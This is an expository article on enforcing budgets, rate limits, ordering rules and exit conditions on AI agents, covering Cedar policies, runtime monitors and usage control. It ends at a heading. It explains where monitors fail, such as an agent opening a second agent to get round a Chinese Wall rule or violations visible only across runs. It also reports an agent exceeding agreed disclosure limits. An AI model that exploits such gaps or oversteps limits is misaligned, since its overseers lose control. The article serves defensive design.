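# Budgets, rate limits, ordering rules and exit conditions for AI agents: constraints that request-by-request authorization cannot express

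## What a check on a single request can and cannot decide

An AI agent is a program in which a language model pursues a goal by calling tools, which are functions that search a database, send a message, edit a file or move money. Authorization is the part of the system that decides which of those calls may go ahead. Much authorization software considers each call separately and allows or denies it based on what the request contains. Many of the limits that organizations want for their agents depend on more than a single request. A budget limits what the calls add up to, a rate limit restricts how quickly they come, and an ordering rule sets which calls must come before others. An exit condition specifies when the agent must leave normal operation and what it must do then. These limits and the limits on single calls make up the agent's envelope, the full set of limits within which it may act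 without asking.

Ordinary business software often works without separate rules of this kind. In conventional distributed systems, the programmer fixes the sequence of calls in code, while an agent assembles the sequence as it runs, from text that mixes instructions with tool results (Zhou and Zhang, 2026, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*). A payroll program that pays each employee once a month follows its steps in order because its code contains no other path. An agent has no such fixed path, so something outside it has to enforce the limits.

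### The path of a tool call

Suppose an agent works in accounts payable, the office that pays a company's suppliers. It has one tool for looking up suppliers, one for requesting approvals from staff and one for paying invoices. Its owners limit each payment to $2,500.

The model inside this agent cannot pay anybody. It produces text, and an orchestrator, the ordinary program around the model, reads the text and calls the tool it names. Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, Amazon Web Services' (AWS's) platform for running agents, puts its controls between the orchestrator and the tools. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains why. A model can misjudge its task, and an attacker can plant instructions in a document or a tool's reply (prompt injection), so a limit that exists only in the model's prompt may fail when it is most needed. Checks inside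 each tool's code are more reliable, but they spread the rules across many services and make them hard to audit.

Suppose the model proposes to pay invoice 1041, for $2,000. AWS's *Policy Overview* describes the steps that follow, using a refund tool as its example:

1. The orchestrator sends the call to a gateway, the single access point between the agent and its tools. The call names the tool and lists the arguments: invoice 1041, $2,000. With it travels an identity token, which states who the user is.
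2. The gateway turns these into an authorization request with four parts. The principal is the identity in the token, the action is the name of the tool, the resource is the gateway itself, and the context holds the arguments.
3. The policy engine evaluates the stored policies against the request and returns allow or deny.
4. On allow, the gateway forwards the call to the payment tool. On deny, the payment never starts.

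The policy engine is the component outside the model that evaluates rules and returns allow or deny. The gateway serves here as the enforcement point, which a call must pass through and where the policy engine's decision takes effect. Both components are also used outside Amazon. *Authorization API 1.0* (Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale, 2026), a standard from the OpenID working group on authorization, defines a common format for the messages between them, so that an enforcement point from one supplier can work with a policy engine from another. A request in this format has nearly the same four parts, with "subject" in place of "principal".

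A request's identity is more trustworthy than its arguments, because the identity comes from a token that the model cannot alter, as AWS notes, while the model writes the arguments itself. A policy can therefore keep the amount below $2,500, but it cannot verify that the supplier billed $2,000. Policies also apply only to requests that go through the gateway. If the agent had a password for the bank's website too, it could pay invoices there and no policy would apply.

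### Cedar: the same input, the same answer

Request-level authorization means deciding whether to allow a call from that call and the attributes supplied with it, without any record of earlier calls. Cedar, an open-source policy language from AWS and the one that AgentCore uses, is a good specimen. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024), in *Cedar*, describe a policy as an effect (permit or forbid), a scope that says which principals, actions and resources it covers, and optional conditions. The limit of $2,500 comes out like this:

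```
permit (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"PaymentTool__pay_invoice",
  resource
)
when { context.input.amount <= 2500 };
```

Cedar denies a request if any forbid policy matches it. Otherwise, Cedar allows the request if at least one permit policy matches and denies it if none does. According to AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, no policy refers to another, and the outcome of each depends only on the principal, action, resource and context, plus the tags that carry details from the identity token.

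Cedar returns the same answer to the same request however often it arrives and, according to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026), regardless of what happened before. More precisely, Cutler and colleagues state that the engine always finishes and always produces the same decision for a given request, set of policies and set of stored data about users and resources. An application can change that stored data between two identical requests, so the decisions can differ.

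Cedar's designers deliberately left out memory, partly for speed. AWS's *How we designed Cedar to be intuitive to use, fast, and safe* explains that the language has no loops, which limits how long a decision can take, and that policies cannot change the application's data, which lets a server evaluate many of them in parallel. Developers report typical decision times under a millisecond, even with hundreds of policies. In the Cedar team's own benchmarks, which used three example applications with random inputs, Cutler and colleagues measured Cedar at roughly 29 to 35 times the speed of OpenFGA and 43 to 81 times that of Rego, two other open-source policy languages. Slow checks delay an agent that makes hundreds of calls in a task more than they delay a person clicking through a website.

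Checking each request on its own also makes decisions easier to audit. Anyone who has kept the request, the stored data and the policies can rerun a past decision and will get the same result, without reconstructing what else the agent was doing at the time.

The benefit Cedar's designers seem to value most is automated analysis. Their software translates policies into logical formulas and passes them to an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values could satisfy a set of constraints. Because a decision depends only on its input, the solver can cover every possible request instead of testing samples. This took 75 milliseconds on average for the example policies. In one example from AWS, a discount policy makes an exception for limited-edition products, and an editor adds a condition that limits the exception to orders above 200 units. The added condition makes the policy permit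 more, because an order for 73 limited-edition items, which the old version refused, is now allowed. The analysis detects this before the policy takes effect. InfoQ reports that AWS put conditions on an agent's history into a separate language, Dogwood, instead of adding them to Cedar because it was reluctant to give up this analysis.

### Clock time is in the request, history is not

A single request can decide a rule such as "only on weekdays" if it includes the time. When Cedar's developers added dates and times to the language in 2024, they considered a function that would return the current time. They rejected it because its value would change from one moment to the next, so the solver could not model it, and even comparing the current time with itself might return false. Instead, the application puts the time into the context of each request, so the same request with the same timestamp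 still gets the same answer. A policy that bans access to documents at weekends tests whether the day of the week in the request is 1 (Sunday) or 7 (Saturday).

A check on a single request can enforce even a rule about elapsed time if the request contains everything the rule compares. One of AWS's sample policies refuses refunds more than 90 days after the order date. The order date and the current time both arrive with the request, so the policy engine can compare them without any memory of earlier requests. In that example, the order date is one of the tool's arguments, so it comes from the model, and a wrong date would produce a wrong answer.

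A check on a single request cannot enforce "at most three payments in five minutes" because the request's timestamp gives only the time of the current payment. AWS's *Temporal policies* likewise distinguishes AgentCore's time-based conditions, which read the clock value in the request, from temporal policies, which depend on what the agent did earlier. It also states that standard Cedar policies consider only the current request.

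### Four rules for the accounts-payable agent

Besides the limit of $2,500 per payment, the owners of the accounts-payable agent want four further rules:

- R1: the agent pays at most $5,000 in any 24 hours.
- R2: the agent makes at most three payments in any five minutes.
- R3: each payment needs an unused approval for the same invoice from the last hour.
- R4: once the agent has spent 90% of the budget, or the approval service has been silent for two minutes, it starts no new payment and hands over to a person.

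All four are stateful constraints, meaning rules under which the decision on a call can depend on earlier events. An event is a recorded request, response or error, with its time and arguments, and a trace is the ordered sequence of events that the policy engine can consult. R1 and R2 are cumulative constraints, because they limit a sum and a count. R3 is a temporal constraint, which concerns the order of events or the time between them. R4 is an exit condition. A session is a group of events that share one history under a given rule. R1 protects the company only if the session includes every payment the agent makes, not just those from one conversation.

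The following table shows three payments over a single day. The amounts come from an example that AWS published with Dogwood, according to InfoQ.

| Time | Amount | Per-payment check (at most $2,500) | Total over the last 24 hours | R1 (at most $5,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | $2,000 | Allow | $2,000 | Holds |
| 11:30 | $2,000 | Allow | $4,000 | Holds |
| 15:00 | $2,000 | Allow | $6,000 | Broken |

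Each payment is $500 under the limit. The 15:00 request is identical whether or not the two earlier payments took place, so a policy engine without a record of them must give the same answer in both cases. The other rules would not have caught the overrun either. R2 permits three payments even within five minutes, and R4 takes effect at $4,500, but the total before the third payment was $4,000.

A lower limit per payment does not fix this. With a $500 cap, the agent could still break R1 with eleven payments instead of three, and it could not pay a legitimate $600 bill. Submitting the payments together does not help either. The standard from Gazitt and colleagues lets an enforcement point put several requests into one message, but it defines them as independent and lets each implementation evaluate them one by one or in parallel. Three payments of $2,000 in one message would get three separate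 answers, each allowing the payment.

A check on a single request can enforce part of R3. Suppose the approval service put the invoice number and the time on each approval and signed it, and the agent had to attach the approval to the payment call. The check could then confirm that the approval is genuine, concerns invoice 1041 and is less than an hour old. Only the requirement that the approval be "unused" would need memory of earlier requests, because a signed approval looks the same the second time it is used as the first.

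R4 departs furthest from a check on a single request. Its first trigger is a running total, as in R1, and its second is the absence of a reply from the approval service. A policy engine that recorded when the service last replied could refuse the next payment request, but the handover to a person cannot wait for that request, which may never come. A decision limited to allow or deny also cannot express a handover. The format from Gazitt and colleagues lets a decision carry further information, including obligations tied to it, but each implementation defines what they mean.

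A Cedar policy could enforce R1 if the application kept a running total of payments and sent it in the context, as it does the time. The policy would then add the new amount and check the result against $5,000. Many authorization systems are stateless and expect the enforcement point to supply every relevant attribute, as Gazitt and colleagues observe, so this approach is normal. Dogwood itself works by filling a context field from recorded events. But a Cedar policy cannot update the total. Another program has to record each payment, drop those older than 24 hours and keep the sum correct when several requests arrive at once. Cedar's developers had already objected to a milder version of this practice, in which applications send a ready-made value such as "it is now working hours". The practice moves part of the rule from the policy into the application, where it is harder to audit. An auditor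 who read only the policy for R1 would see that some number must not exceed $5,000, but not how the application calculates it.

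## Sorting rules by the memory they need

A rule needs memory if the right answer to a request can depend on what happened before it. Take one request, with all its attributes, and two histories that could come before it. After the first history the rule permits the call, and after the second it forbids it. A check that reads only the request has the same input both times, so it gives the same answer both times. If that answer is "allow", it is wrong after the second history. If it is "deny", it is wrong after the first. R1, R2 and R3 each have such a pair of histories:

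| Rule | Request | Allow after this history | Deny after this history |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Pay $2,000 at 15:00 | No payments in the last 24 hours | $2,000 at 09:00 and $2,000 at 11:30 |
| R2 | Pay $100 at 10:04 | Two payments since 10:00 | Three payments since 10:00 |
| R3 | Pay invoice 1041 at 10:00, with the approval from 09:30 | No payment has used the approval | A payment at 09:45 used the approval |

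The result is the same whether the check is a Cedar policy, a language model or a clerk who sees one request at a time. Random answers do not help either. If the check allows the request with probability p, it errs with probability 1 − p after the first history and p after the second. These add up to 1, so at least one is 50% or more.

One option is to accept only one kind of error, such as denying payments that the rules allow. A check that denied every payment would never allow a violation of R1, R2 or R3, but the company would pay nobody. The other option is to change the input, for example by adding the running total to the request.

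### Six classes of rule

The argument shows that a rule needs memory but not how much. To find that out, it helps to split the rule into its separate demands. R3, for instance, demands that an approval came first, that it was for the same invoice, that it is less than an hour old and that no earlier payment used it. Each demand then falls into a class according to the first of these questions that gets a yes:

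1. Does it take two separate runs of the agent to show a violation? The rule compares runs.
2. Can later events always make up for what is missing so far? The rule says that something must eventually happen.
3. Does each request get the same answer whatever came before it? The rule needs no memory.
4. Does the answer depend on how many earlier events there were, or on what they add up to? The rule needs a counter or a sum.
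5. Does the answer depend on a value from an earlier event that nobody could list in advance, such as an invoice number? The rule needs stored data values.
6. If every answer so far is no, does the monitor only have to tell apart a fixed number of situations? A finite number of states is enough. Most rules about order or about doing something only once belong here.

A monitor is a program that reads a trace event by event and reports whether a rule still holds. Its state is whatever it keeps from one event to the next.

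| Class | Example for the accounts-payable agent | Least state that suffices |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | No payment above $2,500 | None |
| Finite number of states | No email outside the company after opening the payroll file | One bit: opened or not |
| Counter or sum | R2 | The times of the last three payments |
| | R1 | The time and amount of each payment in the last 24 hours |
| Stored data values | R3 | The invoice number and time of each unused approval from the last hour |
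| Must eventually happen | Every payment gets an entry in the ledger | A list of payments that have no entry yet |
| Comparison between runs | The payment date that the agent offers a supplier does not depend on confidential notes about that supplier | Two runs that match in everything the agent may take into account |

*Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) likewise separates a cap on each transfer, which needs no memory, from a running budget.

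R4 belongs to several classes. Checking its two triggers requires the record for R1 and the time of the approval service's last reply, while the handover to a person must eventually happen.

The boundary between states and sums is partly a matter of convenience. A $5,000 budget that never resets has a finite number of states, one for each of its 500,001 possible totals in whole cents, but anyone building the monitor would just store the total. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, points out that an unlimited running sum needs a variable that grows without bound, but expects the policies of real systems to need only modest storage. Ferrère, Henzinger and Saraç (2018), in *A Theory of Register Monitors*, prove that monitors able to add stored numbers can check strictly more rules than monitors with only counters, though this difference hardly matters for budgets with a ceiling.

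### How little a monitor can remember

The argument about two histories also applies to a monitor with a partial record, because the monitor has to treat two histories alike if they leave the same record. They can therefore share a record only if the rule gives the same answers after both, for the next request and for every later one. The monitor must also be able to update its record using only the current record and the new event. Fong (2004), in *Access Control By Tracking Shallow Execution History*, states this as the condition that if two histories share a record, adding the same event to both must produce histories that also share a record.

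For R1, a record of only the 24-hour total fails this test. Suppose that at noon the total is $4,000, all from one payment. By 10:00 the next day, that payment will have dropped out of the window if the agent made it at 09:00, but will still count if the agent made it at 11:00. The stored total is the same in both cases, so the monitor cannot calculate the new total from it and has to keep the time and amount of each payment in the window. R2 limits this list to 864 payments, because it allows at most three in each of the day's 288 five-minute intervals.

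Some rules need much less memory, such as Schneider's standard example, a policy that forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. He describes such policies with security automata. A security automaton has a set of states, one or more starting states, and a transition function that gives the next state for each event. In this example, the automaton starts in the state "no file read", where sending is possible. Reading a file moves it to the state "file read", which has no transition for sending. The monitor updates the automaton's state as the program runs, and stops the program if it attempts an event for which the current state has no transition.

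The rule about the payroll file and outside email also needs only one bit, provided that the monitor recognizes every way of sending something outside. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some well hidden, and that the policy's definition of sending must cover them all. If the agent could also upload files to a public website, the monitor would have to count that as sending.

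An early access rule that depends on past access comes from finance, where a market analyst must not advise a company while holding inside knowledge of its competitor. *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) turns this duty into a rule for computers. It groups companies into conflict classes, such as banks and oil companies, and lets each user open the files of at most one company in each class. A new user can open any file, but someone who has opened Oil Company-A's files can no longer open Oil Company-B's, though they can still open Bank-A's. The computer therefore has to remember which files each user has opened, and Brewer and Nash use a table with a row for each user and a column for each file.

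They also tried to express the rule in the Bell-LaPadula model, a military scheme that compares fixed labels on users with fixed labels on files. They could uphold the ban by giving each user a permitted combination of companies in advance, but this took away the user's choice, and if users could choose, the labels no longer enforced the ban. If a colleague falls ill and management wants another user to take over a company's files, management also can't tell from the labels whether that user has already read a competitor's files, and so whether the change is safe.

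The same rule would suit a research agent that works for several clients. Brewer and Nash warn that if the system keeps a separate history for each program a user runs, the user can open one company's files through one program and a competitor's through another. An agent could get around the rule in the same way by starting a second agent.

To enforce the Chinese Wall policy, a monitor needs only the set of files that the user has opened, not the order or number of accesses. Fong calls such a record a shallow history and shows that it is enough for several other well-known policies. One of them classifies a program by what it does first. For example, a program that opens a network connection counts as a browser and can no longer read the user's files.

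A shallow history, which records the set of past events but not their order, is strictly weaker than a full one. Fong's proof uses four events and a policy that accepts only the sequences a, b, c, d and b, a, d, c, along with their prefixes. After a, b the next event must be c, and after b, a it must be d. A shallow history records both as {a, b}, so a monitor that relies on it and allows c after a, b must also allow c after b, a, which the policy forbids.

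R3 has the same difficulty, even without its one-hour limit. Suppose the agent pays invoice 1041 in two installments, each with its own approval. After the first approval and payment, the set of past events contains "approve 1041" and "pay 1041". The second approval leaves the set unchanged, but now another payment should pass. Fong considers monitors that can also delete events from their set, which lets them enforce policies that a plain shallow history cannot. For R3, the monitor would delete an approval once a payment had used it.

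Numbering the approvals would also work. If each payment cites the number of its approval, the monitor can allow a payment when the set contains that approval and no earlier payment citing it. Fong notes more generally that if every event includes its position in the sequence, a set of events holds as much information as the full history. How much memory a rule needs therefore depends partly on what the events contain, which the designer of the tools can often change.

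When approvals can run out, giving an agent a wider permission can break a task that worked before, because an early call may use up a grant that a later call needs (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026, *Agenra*). Ordinary permissions don't have this problem. Suppose the owners let the agent use an invoice's approval to pay the delivery charge as well. If the agent pays the charge first, R3 will block the invoice payment. *Agenra* is a policy language with a formally verified core, and it treats keeping legitimate tasks working as a separate property from safety. To certify a change of permissions, it compares the old and new records of what calls have used up.

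R3 also needs stored data, because it compares the invoice number in the payment with the one in the approval. An automaton with a state for each possible invoice number would need unlimited states. *Sapien* (2026) includes a similar case, in which an agent must refund money but learns the recipient and amount only by reading the transaction history, so the policy can't specify those values in advance. Instead, the policy lets the agent send money only after listing the transactions, and only to a sender and for an amount that appear in the past week's transactions.

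Actual monitors for agents combine these forms of memory. ContrAgent, a system described in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026), turns each rule into a finite automaton. It also keeps counters for quantities such as the tokens an agent has used, and a store of named values such as the caller's identity. At each event, the monitor compares the call with the counters and stored values, then passes only the true-or-false results to the automaton. The automaton can therefore stay small even if the number of possible invoices is unlimited.

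### What refusing calls can and cannot enforce

A monitor may have all the memory a rule needs and still be unable to enforce it. Schneider asked what a mechanism can enforce if it watches a program's steps and can only stop the program. Such a mechanism observes a single run, so the rule must be one that can be checked on each run separately. It has no access to later steps, so it must stop the program if the run so far breaks the rule, even if later steps would have put things right, because the program might end before reaching them. It must also reject a bad run after a finite number of steps, or it would never act. Rules that fit these limits are safety properties, meaning that every violation shows at some finite point in a single run, so a monitor that can only halt a program can enforce only safety properties.

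R1, R2 and R3 all qualify, since the violation shows as soon as the forbidden payment is attempted. An enforcement point for agents usually denies a call and lets the agent continue, whereas Schneider's mechanism ends the program. He also considers monitors that can do either, and finds that they enforce exactly the same set of rules. Several monitors can run side by side and together enforce all their rules, so each requirement in R3 can have its own monitor.

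The rule that every payment must get a ledger entry does not qualify, because the agent could still make the entry however long it has been missing. ContrAgent leaves such a rule pending until the required response arrives, and marks it as failed only when the session ends without one. This is useful for grading recorded runs, but by then the payment has already gone out.

Schneider discusses a related case, in which a customer pays and the seller must provide the service. An automaton can forbid the seller to do anything else after the payment, but it cannot guarantee the service, because the seller may stop. A similar rule could forbid the accounts-payable agent to make any call after a payment except the ledger entry. This is a safety property and needs one bit of memory. It would catch an agent that went on to other work without making the entry, but not one that crashed.

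Adding a deadline such as "within ten minutes" makes the rule a safety property, because a missed deadline is a definite violation at a definite time. But a monitor still cannot prevent the violation by refusing calls, because time keeps passing after the program stops. Schneider notes that a limit on the number of steps, instead of seconds, would be enforceable, since stopping the program prevents further steps.

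A monitor that can do more than refuse actions can sometimes enforce more rules. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) compares four kinds of monitor. A truncation automaton can only halt the program, much like Schneider's. A suppression automaton can also drop single actions and let the program continue, and an insertion automaton can add actions of its own. An edit automaton can do all of this. The paper requires that any monitor's output obey the rule, and that a run that already obeyed the rule keep its meaning.

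The results depend on how strictly one reads the second requirement. If the monitor must let through each action of a good run before it looks at the next, and the program can produce any sequence of actions, then all four kinds of monitor enforce only safety properties. For example, an unpaired payment breaks the ledger rule, so the monitor would have to change the payment. But the ledger entry might have come next, making the run a good one that the monitor should have left alone.

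If the monitor may delay actions, an edit automaton can enforce any rule that applies to each finite run separately. It holds actions back until the sequence so far obeys the rule, then releases them together. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of a market where customers take apples and pay for them. The monitor lets the two actions through as a pair. If a customer takes apples without paying straight away, it issues a warning and aborts the transaction. For the accounts-payable agent, the monitor would hold each payment until the agent had written the ledger entry.

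Whether this works for an agent depends on the tool. Ligatti and colleagues say the strict reading is often the right one for interactive programs, which need an action to return a value before they continue. An agent reads the result of most calls before it chooses the next. If the ledger entry has to include the bank's confirmation number, the agent cannot write it while the monitor is holding the payment. Delaying works better for calls whose results the agent does not need, such as sending a notice. Inserting actions also has limits, since a monitor without the ledger's password cannot write the entry itself.

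Some of these rules have a simpler remedy. Ligatti and colleagues observe that a monitor can enforce more rules if other software has already ruled out some sequences. Their example is a system that adds instructions to every program so that it closes its files on exit. The monitor can then let a program open a file, because the added instructions will close it. Similarly, if the payment tool wrote the ledger entry itself, in ordinary code, the agent could not forget to write it.

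### Violations that no single run contains

Every class so far concerns what happened in one run. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule that can't be checked from the complete history of one run. A scheduling assistant is finding a time for a team meeting. It may share when its user is free or busy, but its proposals may not depend on why the user is busy. In one run, a busy slot is an ordinary meeting, and the assistant offers slot 10. In another run, the same slot is a confidential interview, and the assistant offers slot 11. Both runs have the same free and busy slots, and both offers are for free slots. Only the reason differs, so the reason has affected what the assistant disclosed.

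Pandey and colleagues write the rule as a condition on every pair of runs t and t′:

if low(t) = low(t′) and D(hi(t)) = D(hi(t′)), then α(obs(t)) = α(obs(t′)).

Here low is the declared purpose and other ordinary inputs, and hi is the sensitive context, in this case the full calendar. The function D keeps the part of the context that the purpose authorizes, the free or busy status of each slot. The disclosure is obs, and α keeps the parts of it that matter to the policy, such as the slots on offer. If everything the assistant may use is the same in two runs, what it discloses must also be the same.

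The central theorem is proved by applying the condition to a single run. t and t′ are then the same run, so their disclosures are equal and the condition holds. Every run therefore complies when taken alone, and a monitor that checks single runs and never raises a false alarm cannot detect any violation of the rule, however much of the run it records and however capable a model it uses. As Pandey and colleagues say, the underlying idea is older. Schneider had already used information flow as his example of a policy that is not a property of single runs.

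Information-flow tracking, which labels sensitive data and follows it through a run, does not solve the problem. The number 11 carries no sensitive label, because the assistant may disclose which slots are free. Pandey and colleagues examined the published designs of six guards for agents, including two advanced information-flow trackers, and found that none compares two runs. A guard could block every disclosure after the assistant has read the reasons, but that would also block nearly all legitimate proposals.

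They also put the example before nine language models, which judged it one action at a time. There were ten versions of the scenario with three repetitions each, or 30 trials per model:

| Trials in which the model blocked at least one action, or flagged the pair | Score of each model, apart from exceptions | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling violation, one action at a time | 0 of 30 (eight models) | Kimi-K2.6: 3 of 30 |
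| Harmless control, one action at a time | 0 of 30 (seven models) | DeepSeek V4 Pro: 2 of 30; Kimi-K2.6: 1 of 30 |
| Openly forbidden forwarding of data, one action at a time | 30 of 30 (all nine models) | None |
| Scheduling violation, both runs shown together | 30 of 30 (eight models) | Llama-4-Maverick: 17 of 30 |

The top row was bound to look roughly like this because none of the individual actions is objectionable. Kimi's three blocks do not contradict the theorem, since it also blocked a harmless control. The Llama-4-Maverick result is more informative because it shows that a monitor that sees both runs can still miss the difference between them.

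The most striking failures in *Local Allow, Global Deny* belong to another class. Pandey and colleagues ran Qwen3-30B, an open-weight model, as an agent on a calendar task in which each disclosure was acceptable but the total could exceed what the user had agreed to. The agent went over the limit in 22 of 60 runs. A guard that compared each action with the declared purpose left 20 failures, a difference that chance could easily explain. A guard that tracked cumulative disclosure and denied any action that would exceed the limit left no failures, and it blocked nothing in 120 control runs.

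These 22 failures are like the three payments of $2,000 under R1. A sum is enough to catch them, and the guard's perfect score mainly confirms that it added correctly. The scheduling violation would have passed the same guard, since each run discloses no more than it should. There is also no evidence yet that agents often commit these violations. A second model, Gemma-4, never exceeded the cumulative limit in 60 runs. In a separate audit of the scheduling rule, Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed no dependence on the hidden reason in 80 episodes. That puts the rate below about 4% per episode with 95% confidence, but only on that one synthetic task.

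That audit also shows how easily a comparison of runs can go wrong. The first analysis showed an apparent leak that was statistically significant and stable across repetitions. When Pandey and colleagues read the raw outputs, they found that the agent had offered the same slots in both conditions. Their software had been counting a word whose phrasing happened to vary. A language model may also offer different slots on two attempts even if nothing in the calendar has changed, so an auditor has to compare how often each offer occurs over many runs, and the result is a statistical estimate.

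The auditor needs to compare runs that match in everything the agent may use and differ only in what it may not use. Ordinary work seldom produces such runs, so a longer log alone does not provide the comparison. Pandey and colleagues therefore leave a designer who wants to detect such violations with three options: accept false alarms, audit the agent offline with purpose-built pairs of cases, or compare runs during operation.

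A system can avoid this problem by withholding the confidential information from the step that makes the offers. If the component that proposes meeting times receives only the free and busy slots, the reasons behind them cannot influence its proposals. Similarly, the accounts-payable agent could use a separate step to offer payment dates, which would receive invoices and due dates but not the confidential notes. This requires an extra run of the model, and the notes can no longer improve the offers in legitimate ways.

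## Usage control, in which decisions continue during use and change attributes

A Cedar policy can compare a running total with $5,000, but it cannot change the total, and its decision is final once a call has started. In usage control, policies also specify how the total changes when the agent pays, and the system can withdraw a permission while the agent is still using it.

*The UCONABC Usage Control Model* (Park and Sandhu, 2004) sets out the best-known version of usage control, UCON-ABC. In older access models, a permission can be used repeatedly until an administrator removes it. That suits an employee who reads files, but not a customer who has bought $10 worth of reading or the right to print a document twice. Such permissions shrink with use, as the agent's budget does.

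### Who uses what, and on what grounds

In UCON-ABC, a subject exercises a right on an object. For a payment, the subject is the agent, the object is the invoice and the right is to pay. Subjects and objects have attributes, such as the agent's role or the invoice's amount. Only an administrator can change an immutable attribute, while a mutable attribute changes as a side effect of use. The system works out whether the agent has the right when the agent tries to exercise it, instead of keeping a table of who may do what.

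The letters A, B and C stand for the factors that a decision can depend on. Authorizations (A) test the attributes of the subject and the object. Obligations (B) are actions that somebody must perform before or during the use, such as accepting a license agreement. That person may not be the requester, as when a parent must agree before a child joins a website. Conditions (C) test the environment, such as the time of day or system load.

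Akaichi and Kirrane (2022), in *Usage Control Specification, Enforcement, and Robustness*, note that some writers call actions required before access "provisions" and reserve "obligations" for those required afterwards. Park and Sandhu leave duties after use out of their core model because these cannot affect the decision on the current request. The rule that every payment must get a ledger entry is such a duty, so UCON-ABC enforces it no better than the monitors that only refuse calls, though a missing entry could be a reason to deny the next request.

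The three factors overlap. Park and Sandhu show three ways to write the rule that a junior doctor may operate only if a senior doctor is present. It can be a condition that compares the current time with the senior doctors' duty hours, an obligation on a senior doctor to agree to be there, or an authorization that checks a list of the senior doctors on duty. They leave the choice to the system's designer.

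### Sixteen core models

Each core model has a short name. "Pre" or "on" shows whether the system decides before the use or keeps deciding during it, and the letter gives the factor. A digit shows when attributes change: 0 for never, 1 for before the use, 2 for during it and 3 for after it. R1 fits preA1, since the system checks the agent's spending before the payment and also updates it before the payment. There are 24 possible combinations, of which Park and Sandhu keep 16:

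| Model | 0: no update | 1: before | 2: during | 3: after | Example for the accounts-payable agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| preA | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Pay only within the budget |
| onA | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | End the payment run once spending reaches $4,500 |
| preB | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | A clerk confirms the supplier's bank details first |
| onB | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | A supervisor clicks "continue" every 30 minutes |
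| preC | Yes | No | No | No | Pay only in office hours |
| onC | Yes | No | No | No | End the run if the approval service falls silent |

Conditions never come with updates, because checking the surroundings by definition changes no attribute. Park and Sandhu also omit the models preA2 and preB2, which would decide only before the use but update attributes during it. They argue that an update with no effect on the current use can wait until the use is over.

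*Formal Model and Policy Specification of Usage Control* (Zhang, Parisi-Presicce and colleagues, 2005) restores preA2 and preB2 because an update during one use may affect another. This seems the better choice for an agent that does several things at once. If a long job reported its spending only at the end, other jobs would use an outdated total until then.

The digits can be combined. In one of Park and Sandhu's examples, at most ten people may use an object at a time. The system lets an eleventh in and then removes whoever started first. It has to record each start time before use and delete it afterwards, so the model is onA13. If the system instead removes whoever has been idle longest, it also has to update each user's last-activity time during use, and the model becomes onA123.

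### The life of one payment

Zhang and colleagues rewrote UCON in an extended form of the temporal logic of actions, a language for statements about sequences of states. Each use starts in the state "initial". When the subject asks for access, the state becomes "requesting", and the system then changes it to "denied" or "accessing". A use in progress finishes in the state "end" if the subject stops it, or "revoked" if the system does.

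In this notation R1 looks roughly as follows, with "once" meaning "at some earlier point in this use":

```
permitaccess(agent, invoice, pay) →
    once( tryaccess(agent, invoice, pay)
          and agent.spent + invoice.amount ≤ 5000 )
    and once( preupdate(agent.spent) )

preupdate(agent.spent):
    agent.spent′ = agent.spent + invoice.amount
```

The arrow means "only if", and the prime marks the value after the update. The system may permit the payment only if the agent requested it when the budget had room for it and the system has since added the amount to the total. Each policy states only a necessary condition, so R1, R2 and R3 can all apply to the same payment.

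The rule is a small variation on Park and Sandhu's example of a customer with prepaid credit, who may open an e-book if the credit covers the price. In that example the system subtracts the price before the customer starts reading.

With the three payments of $2,000 from earlier, the states and the total change like this:

| Time | Step | State of the payment afterwards | Spent afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
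| 09:00 | The agent requests the first payment | Requesting | $0 |
| | The total would be $2,000, so the system adds the amount | Requesting | $2,000 |
| | The system permits the payment | Accessing | $2,000 |
| | The payment finishes | End | $2,000 |
| 11:30 | The second payment goes through the same steps | End | $4,000 |
| 15:00 | The agent requests the third payment | Requesting | $4,000 |
| | The total would be $6,000, so the system denies it | Denied | $4,000 |

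UCON updates attributes only before, during or after a use, and no use takes place at 09:00 the next morning, so the first $2,000 is not subtracted from "spent". The simplest remedy is to store the list of recent payments, which R1 needs anyway, as the attribute and calculate "spent" from it at each request. At 09:30 that morning, "spent" is then $2,000, and another payment of $2,000 can go ahead.

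The timing of the update also matters. If the system added the amount only after the payment, as Park and Sandhu do for services that charge by the minute, payments in progress would not count toward the limit. Updating before the payment avoids this but also counts payments the bank later rejects. The policy then needs a second update to subtract the rejected amount, so the first update acts as a reservation.

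### Ending a use that has already begun

One part of R4 stops new payments once the approval service has been silent for two minutes. Suppose the agent pays invoices in runs that last up to an hour, and that the system treats the whole run as one use. The silence then becomes an ongoing condition:

```
always( state(agent, payments, run) = accessing
        and now − lastReply ≥ 120 seconds
        → revokeaccess(agent, payments, run) )
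```

Suppose the run begins at 10:00:00 and the approval service last replies at 10:06:30. At 10:07:30, after 60 seconds without a reply, the run is still in the state "accessing". At 10:08:30, after 120 seconds, the system revokes the run and the state becomes "revoked". Zhang and colleagues allow a different update after a revocation than after a normal end, so the system could also record the time and reason for the revocation.

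R4's other trigger, spending 90% of the budget, can be written as an ongoing authorization on the same run. Payments of $2,000, $2,000 and $600 bring the total to $4,600, which exceeds the $4,500 threshold, so the system revokes the run. Each payment is itself a short use, and its update to "spent" can end the run, which is the longer use containing it. If every payment also requires a run in progress, the revocation blocks new payments, but a payment that has already reached the bank can finish.

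The handover to a person is harder to express in the core model. A revocation stops the run, but none of the model's six states means "waiting for a person", and nothing in the model makes the system call one.

### How implementations notice a change

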